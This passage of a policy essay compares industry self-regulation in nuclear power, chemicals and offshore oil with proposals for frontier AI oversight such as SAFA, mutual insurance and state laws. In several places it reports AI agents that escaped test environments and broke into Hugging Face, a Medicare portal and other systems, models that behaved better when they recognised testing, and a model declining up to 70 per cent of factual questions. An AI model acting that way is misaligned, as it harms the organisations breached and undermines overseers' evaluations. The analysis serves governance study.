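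The findings on accidents and pollution are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its workers, so the company has good reason to use advice on preventing accidents, and a programme without penalties can help by supplying it. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, and cutting emissions often costs the company more than it gains, so advice alone is not enough.

### Outside auditors

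The American association gradually accepted that it needed better checks. In 1996 it introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers, which looked at whether a company had suitable management systems but did not audit its emissions or its compliance with the law. The reviews do not seem to have made companies more open. When a campaign group asked member plants in 1998 for safety and environmental information that the programme required them to share, only a quarter were willing and able to supply it.

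Quality Digest reports that the share of the programme's requirements that went beyond American regulations fell from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent by 2002. That year the association decided to make certification by outside auditors compulsory. The scheme began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Accredited firms visit each member's headquarters and plants, and the member has to renew its certificate every three years.

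The association added an independent check to an existing programme, which created something close to a natural experiment. Researchers could compare how members' plants changed after 2005 with how other chemical plants changed over the same years. The published version of the emissions study (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) makes the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also finds no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement.

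The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. They certify that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the certificate does not require any particular level of emissions. INPO's inspectors also grade how well a plant runs. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest in an earlier draft (2014) that companies already wanted to follow the safety rules, so an auditor added little.

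King has since written, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), argues that successful programmes need impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members. The chemical industry added the checks, but the evidence so far does not show that they were enough.

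### The advice of the Deepwater Horizon commission

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama's commission of inquiry became interested in INPO, and two INPO officials took part in a commission meeting that August. Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility with a nuclear plant, told Claims Journal that a similar body for oil would have spread the lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

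In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission recommended that the industry create a safety institute on INPO's principles. It thought oil companies had plenty of money to pay for an institute and the same motive as the utilities, since one company's accident had put the whole industry's future in doubt. The government also had an unusually strong way to support the institute. The public owns the oil under federal waters, so officials could refuse to let a company drill unless it joined.

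But the commission also saw why copying INPO exactly would not work. A utility runs its own reactor, whereas several companies share the work on a drilling rig. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig and employed nine of the men who died, and Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. An inspector who looked only at BP would have missed many of the mistakes. Rigs also move between sites with different geology, and the technology keeps changing, so inspectors would find operations harder to compare.

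Rivalry between oil companies was another obstacle. They compete on technology, and the government's chief offshore regulator warned that they might not want competitors' experts looking closely at their equipment. Executives also wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission thought these divisions could be overcome, since nuclear utilities had reportedly behaved like "independent" baronies until the Three Mile Island accident.

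The commission was most worried about the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, which wrote safety standards and also lobbied against regulation. Industry officials told the commission that API's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The government had adopted many of API's standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses. API had also resisted for years a rule that would have made every operator adopt a full safety management system. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both.

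The commission therefore insisted that the new institute stay separate from API. It wanted the institute's own staff to inspect companies, with help from experts on loan, and suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers. It also cited Responsible Care as a successful precedent that owed more to peer pressure than to formal sanctions, although a decade earlier King and Lenox had found no evidence of improvement.

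### What the oil industry built

API rejected the commission's criticism and said it was already developing a deepwater safety programme, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. This led to the Center for Offshore Safety, which API set up in 2011 within its own organisation. The industry thus accepted a safety body but did not separate it from its lobbyists.

The Center shares lessons and good practice, and helps companies improve their safety management systems. Unlike INPO, it does not send teams to grade every operator. Federal rules now require operators to have these systems and get them audited every three years. OTC's *Center for Offshore Safety* notes that the Center's members analysed the results in 2020 and 2023. The government's offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), separately analysed the audits from late 2020 to late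 2023. BSEE's *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024) recommends better oversight by its staff and changes to the rules to close gaps in how the systems perform, so the regulator evidently does not think the present audits are enough.

The Center also publishes safety data from its members. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog that credits the Center with real progress on safety management, compared the Center's count of deaths with the government's count of deaths from occupational causes.

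| Year | Deaths in the Center's reports | Occupational deaths in BSEE's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 12 |

Much of the gap comes from incomplete membership. The Center's members accounted for 78 per cent of the hours worked offshore in 2024. At least six of the 12 deaths happened at facilities run by non-members, though four of these were from one helicopter crash. But the death in 2024 occurred during work for a member, so incomplete membership does not explain the whole gap.

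The list of non-members is more troubling than the percentage. It includes several significant Gulf operators and most of the big drilling contractors, among them Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon. The Center learns about a contractor's accidents only when the contractor is working for a member. Contractors make up about 80 per cent of the workers on rigs, and federal inspectors have little power over them either, according to Claims Journal's *Oil Drilling in Gulf Safer, but Concerns Linger, Report Says* (2023).

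A National Academies study gives the best independent assessment of the industry since the spill. World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023) reports that the study found considerable but uneven improvement in how companies manage the risk of a major accident, with critical gaps remaining. According to Safety+Health, the study found "little evidence" of joint work on safety culture, which the commission had most wanted the industry to tackle together. The study cannot separate the Center's influence from that of the new federal rules, which probably did more because they apply to every operator.

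The government has since undone part of its own reform. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) lists the creation of BSEE, a regulator with "a singular focus on safety," among the main changes after the spill. By August 2026 the government had merged BSEE with the bureau that leases offshore tracts to oil companies, according to the *2020-2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) from MMA, the merged agency. MMA may still regulate safety well, but it now has to weigh safety against other responsibilities.

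### The parts that were hard to copy

Companies in all three industries had a reason to organise, because an accident at one could hurt the others, and the largest mostly joined. They readily agreed to write codes, hold meetings and exchange information, but were slower to accept frequent inspections of each member's performance, with consequences for those that did badly. WANO came closest to this, but its reviews were infrequent and it had little power over a member that ignored them.

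These cases cannot show which of INPO's conditions matters most, because each copy lacked several. Responsible Care's certification is the closest to a test of a single condition, and it suggests that independent checks achieve little when they examine paperwork and systems instead of results. The difference between Responsible Care's records on accidents and pollution suggests that voluntary programmes work best where good conduct is also profitable.

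The copies also cast doubt on whether an industry body can make up for a weak government. TEPCO's regulator did not press it about tsunamis, and neither did WANO. Most of the offshore contractors that federal inspectors could barely reach were also outside the Center. INPO worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, and none of the copies did as well without such a regulator.

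## Whether frontier AI developers share a fate and form a small group

INPO's founders feared one another's accidents, and its members were few enough to watch each other closely. There are even fewer frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026, three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their talks on a standards body began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. It is less clear how much one developer's failure would harm the others.

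### The order against Fable 5

In mid-June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 but disputed the concerns (Montti, 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the order (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*).

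The White House then asked OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5.6, to offer the model only to a few partners officials had approved. Officials reportedly thought it was about as capable as Anthropic's. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) adds that the government was approving customers one at a time. OpenAI said this should not become the norm, partly because it kept the model from people who defend computer systems. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

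This resembles what happened after Three Mile Island, when new rules applied to every plant owner. But the government restricted GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do, and might have done so even if it had never had a dispute with Anthropic. The order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree. The two companies also fared differently, since Anthropic had to withdraw models it had already released, while OpenAI only had to delay a wide release.

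Earlier that month, President Trump had asked developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for a 30-day review, but officials had not settled how the reviews would work. Case-by-case decisions weaken the sense of a shared fate, because a developer may gain more from staying on good terms with officials than from helping to raise its rivals' standards.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time, and they acted autonomously (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

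The breach has so far done OpenAI's competitors little harm that outsiders can see. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. Neither response burdened other developers. But the breach strengthened the case for stricter reporting rules, which would apply to all developers, and it may have encouraged the talks on a standards body.

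Insurers have behaved more like the investors who sold nuclear shares in 1979. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that their withdrawal could reduce the use of AI. Every developer would then lose business, including those whose models had caused no losses.

### When a rival gains

Some of one developer's troubles help the others. When OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and press reports at the time said that over 100 customers had contacted Anthropic. In February 2026 the Defense Department broke with Anthropic over the limits the company set on military use, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. These were disputes over management and policy, not accidents, but they show how quickly an AI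 developer's staff and customers can move to a competitor, whereas a Pennsylvania household could not switch to another utility after Three Mile Island.

A safety failure at one AI company probably helps its rivals if it is small and hurts them if it is large. Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that customers can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well. A company whose chatbot often invents facts loses business to more reliable rivals, so competition encourages some kinds of safety. Customers are much worse at judging the risk of a rare disaster. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to turn the public and the government against the whole industry, and perhaps to cause a long slump in AI development.

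That prediction is plausible but untested, because no AI accident has come close to that scale. A government that considers AI vital to national security might protect the industry after a disaster, and developers that expect to be rescued have less reason to fear each other's mistakes. Trout acknowledges that the more one expects a regulatory backlash, the less one should expect a bailout.

### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

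The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners share the cost of an accident, but no law does the same for AI developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic losses that the company responsible cannot pay. Victims would have more money to draw on, and each developer would have a financial reason to monitor the others. A Lawfare article on the same idea stresses that the leading companies know much more about their technology than regulators do, which would make them better monitors.

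Trout doubts that joint liability would be enough, because reactor owners were jointly liable before Three Mile Island but organised only after the accident, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026) that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, as the utilities did with NEIL. The mutual would enforce standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. The three argue that the courts cannot do this job because they are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

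All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products, so they have a commercial interest in insurance as a solution. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the underlying research predates the job and that the company did not pay for it.

A mutual insurer creates a shared fate directly, because the members' premiums pay for each member's accidents. It also makes some safety research worth funding. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would reduce expected losses by $10 million at each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but a mutual covering all five would reduce its expected losses by $50 million. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded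 in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick. Brick houses also protected their neighbours.

### Would the law have to compel it?

Trout's 2025 paper concludes that developers are unlikely to set up such a mutual on their own. Overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance, and the largest companies can insure themselves through subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers do not want the business either. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million.

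Trout therefore wants a law that requires the few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes, and bars them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Developers could meet the requirement most cheaply by forming a mutual. If they failed to agree on one, the government would make insurance companies provide the coverage jointly, at a higher price. The law could also protect developers from antitrust claims when they cooperated on safety.

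The main practical objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, expect insurers to struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that insurers can still set conditions, as cyber insurers do when they require stronger login security, and can charge more for larger operations. This is a fair answer, but pricing by size encourages a developer to sell less while giving it little reason to take more care.

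A mutual of three members would also be fragile. If each member paid an annual premium of 7.5 per cent on $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $450 million a year, and a single full claim would use up more than four years of premiums. It would need outside investors or the right to demand more money from its members after an accident. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle extreme AI risks, and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

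The mutual might even prefer low standards. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low, since a developer that met them would owe nothing. Trout recognises this danger and favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The proposal therefore depends on liability law as well as an insurance requirement, and it would do little about harms that nobody can trace to one developer.

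### How many developers there are

In late 2026, three developers had public models roughly as capable as the best anywhere, namely Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A broader definition of the frontier that includes companies within about a year of the leaders adds Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. That makes at least eight companies, still far fewer than INPO's members.

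The number of developers matters even if they all mean well. Trout cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful step becomes more likely as more people can take it independently. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 14 per cent with three developers and 34 per cent with eight. Review by other developers could catch some of these mistakes, but only at companies that agreed to it.

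The three companies planning SAFA are the leaders, so those most likely to reach a dangerous capability first would be members. The Information did not name Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers among the companies in the talks. Meta and xAI trailed the leaders, probably by months rather than years. The research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate in early 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023.

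Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and alter them. This makes it very hard to keep outsiders out of the group. Reactor licences kept outsiders from undercutting INPO's members, but nobody needs a licence to download a model, and a developer cannot recall one after publishing it. Users can also train away a model's safeguards, so the person responsible for an accident may not be a developer.

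If SAFA's members agreed to hold back a dangerous capability for a year, and open-weight developers reached it seven months after the members did, the agreement would delay its release by seven months. For the other five, the members would lose customers while anyone could download the capability. The delay could be valuable, for instance for repairing vulnerable software before attackers had the same tools, but a standard that outsiders can undercut so quickly will be difficult to maintain.

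### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, allow for the possibility that competitors will not adopt similar measures. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google reserved broader discretion in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

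Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the world might end up less safe.

These clauses make some sense, because one company's restraint prevents little additional harm if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. But they also link the companies' standards. If one developer loosens its safeguards, a second may cite it as a reason to do the same, and a third may cite both. The least careful developer then has a large influence on how careful the others are, even if it belongs to no industry body.

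The utilities of 1979 did not need such clauses because they were local monopolies and could adopt INPO's standards without losing customers to a less careful company. They also expected to be running the same plants for decades. Many AI executives seem to believe that the first company to build a vastly more capable system will gain a decisive advantage, which makes a rival's disapproval five years from now look unimportant. Trout cites press reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release.

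A joint body could reduce this pressure by assuring each member that the others were keeping to the standard. That would help most among the three leaders, who have the most to fear from one another, but it would not stop a member from loosening its safeguards in response to xAI or DeepSeek.

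## Inspection and public backing for frontier AI

If Anthropic promises to hold back a dangerous model, OpenAI needs a way to know that it has. Frontier AI has no inspectors like INPO's to confirm this. But developers have tried several things that resemble parts of INPO's work, and in 2026 both they and the White House planned more.

### Warnings about incidents

The nearest equivalent to INPO's incident reports is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse models, and new capabilities that could be dangerous. A company that discovers a trick for getting advice on biological weapons out of its chatbot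 can now warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. The Forum has published little about how often this happens, and no inspector checks whether members act on a warning.

OpenAI also publishes accounts of misbehaviour by its agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It had released 19 by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June an agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. By comparison, an American nuclear plant has six working days to send INPO a first version of its most urgent reports.

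Other developers have had similar accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has disclosed a testing incident too. If the same fault appeared at three nuclear companies, INPO would probably issue one of its mandatory reports. Anyone can read OpenAI's accounts, which is an advantage over INPO's reports, but no other developer has to act on them.

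### Testing a competitor's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer inspection in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse such as making drugs or biological weapons. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most measures, a result Anthropic had no commercial reason to report. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

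The exercise showed that direct competitors can examine each other's products fairly. But each company chose its own tests, so the results did not produce a grade, and neither company had to fix the problems the other found.

They also examined only the models. INPO's inspectors spend much of their time examining a plant's managers, and managers at AI companies can ignore warnings too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Testing the finished model would not have revealed this, but interviewing the safety staff might have, although INPO's interviews did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse.

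Developers would probably resist letting competitors' employees into their offices for two weeks, because the visitors would learn how they build their models. They have been more willing to admit specialists from outside the industry. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published report. That October, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's own assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and published its disagreements. This review is the closest yet to an INPO evaluation, but Anthropic volunteered for it.

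Plant managers know when INPO is coming, and AI evaluators face a similar problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did.

| | Access | Agreed criteria | Follow-up | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO evaluation | Staff, records and simulator exercises | Yes, for 15 areas of work | The next team checks the fixes | A grade that affects insurance and standing with other chief executives |
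| Forum agreement | What members choose to share | Only on the kinds of information to share | None published | None published |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | Released models, with some safeguards off | No | None required | Publicity |
| Outside evaluators | Usually models, sometimes internal documents | No | Up to the developer | Publicity |
| OpenAI's published cases | What OpenAI chooses to publish | No | Up to OpenAI | Publicity and pressure from governments |

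### The lack of agreed measures

Some written standards of good practice exist. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for developers to assess certain severe risks, document their safeguards and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Each signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable. The White House also has a framework for evaluating models, which it reviewed with several companies in August 2026. It will not release the framework, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot use it to judge a company.

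Auditors have also begun to write criteria. The American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurer that employs Trout, now offer a joint assessment of AI agents, with new technical tests every quarter. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, calls this a promising step in *Schellman CEO*.

None of this gives developers a shared measure like the nuclear industry's count of unplanned shutdowns. OpenAI's 19 cases cannot serve as one, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents performed or how many incidents it left out. A rate of unauthorised actions per million tasks would be more useful, but developers would have to agree on what counts as unauthorised and trust one another to look for it equally hard, since a company with poor monitoring would otherwise appear safest.

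### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly everything else known about the body, including its tentative name, SAFA, comes from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the three companies planned to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

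Li Jia's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the most detailed account of that article outside its paywall. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or who could join. The first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

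The group was considering well-known people for its leadership, including Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

The three companies do not appear to have announced a launch date, a chief executive or any rules since then. INPO's founders announced their plan in June 1979 and had set up the institute by December, so SAFA is not yet late by that standard.

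The reported tasks would fill some gaps, especially in incident reporting and the choice of auditors. But they include nothing like INPO's visits to examine how a company is run. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. SAFA is modelled on FINRA, but as reported, it would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor like the SEC. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public concern, without necessarily solving the problem.

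### How the federal plan stalled

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. Thomas set out a detailed version in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He thought the industry would have to provide most of the money, because the testers would need expensive computers and very good staff.

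The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the order did not win enough support within the administration. Li attributes the failure largely to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

The 30-day review that Trump had introduced in June went through a similar struggle. A May draft would have given the government 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

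On 29 September, five days after The Information's article on SAFA, Trump and the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a short accord. Each company promised to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

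The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated these dates. As a former SEC chair, he knows better than most officials what supervising an industry body involves.

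The accord may make SAFA less necessary, because its signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards. It has the advantage of including Meta and xAI, two of the companies most able to undercut the other three. But a standard that all six companies must accept may well be weaker than one written by three of them, much as the oil industry's standards drifted towards what almost any operator could meet.

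### A regulator to stand behind the industry

Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew a favourable view of industry consortia from aviation and nuclear power, which is a good reason to want a body like SAFA. In both industries, though, the consortium operated alongside a strong regulator.

The nearest federal counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements and cannot license or fine developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and the newsletter Superintelligence lists newer ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some members of SAFA's working group doubted that the Center had the resources for increasingly complex tests. The Center's name now has "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources*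 (2026) describes concerns that such reporting could compromise the Center's independence.

The government's June order against Fable 5 showed that it has power over AI developers, but that power does not reliably support self-regulation. A nuclear utility knows roughly what will prompt the NRC to intervene, and that keeping its INPO grade high makes this less likely. An AI developer cannot know whether following SAFA's standards would protect it from another such order, because the government's criteria are secret. Smaller developers have also complained, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a critic who accuses officials of concocting a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public.

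The firmest legal duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

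Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits will be more frequent than INPO's visits, but a developer may release several models between audits, while a reactor changes little in the two years between visits.

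An industry body could build on these laws, with SAFA writing the detailed standards that auditors in Illinois apply. But the penalties are small for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The maximum for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is also the most that the ESRB can fine a publisher for hiding content in a video game. Some of the state laws may not survive, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

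### Would the leaders write rules against their rivals?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Li reports similar fears that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have no part in writing its standards.

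Standards bodies have been misused in this way. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal, and it lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this conduct. The steel makers had also argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard, and some of them may have believed it. An outsider would find it just as hard to tell whether a rule against releasing open models was meant to protect safety or to eliminate cheap competition.

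Defenders of SAFA can answer that only the leading developers know enough to write useful tests, and that a threshold based on a model's capabilities would exempt small companies, whatever their business. Both points are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if people from outside the industry had a majority on the board, as they have had at the NASD and its successor since the Nasdaq scandal.

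Antitrust law could also prevent useful cooperation among the leading developers. Common tests and incident reports carry little legal risk, because they leave each company free to decide what to sell. An agreement to delay a dangerous model is riskier, because customers lose a product that competition would have given them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A 2004 law reduces the antitrust penalties for standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but it does not protect the companies that take part. Developers that want to agree on a pause would be much safer with an exemption from Congress.

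### Constitutional limits

A SAFA that developers could leave at will would raise few constitutional questions, but one with FINRA's powers would raise several, because American courts are suspicious of laws that let private companies regulate their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the producers of most of the country's coal, together with their miners, to fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld another coal law, under which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission decided whether to approve them.

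The usual remedy is therefore to have a government agency approve the rules and review the penalties. Courts still disagree about how much review is enough. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expelling a developer from a compulsory SAFA would force it out of the frontier AI business, so a court would probably require at least as much government involvement. No federal agency has both the authority and the staff to provide it.

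### Who chooses the auditor

Desai mainly criticises the White House accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the review to the parts that work well and publish a favourable report. SAFA's planned qualifications for auditors would deal with some of this, but the companies under audit would be writing the rules for their auditors.

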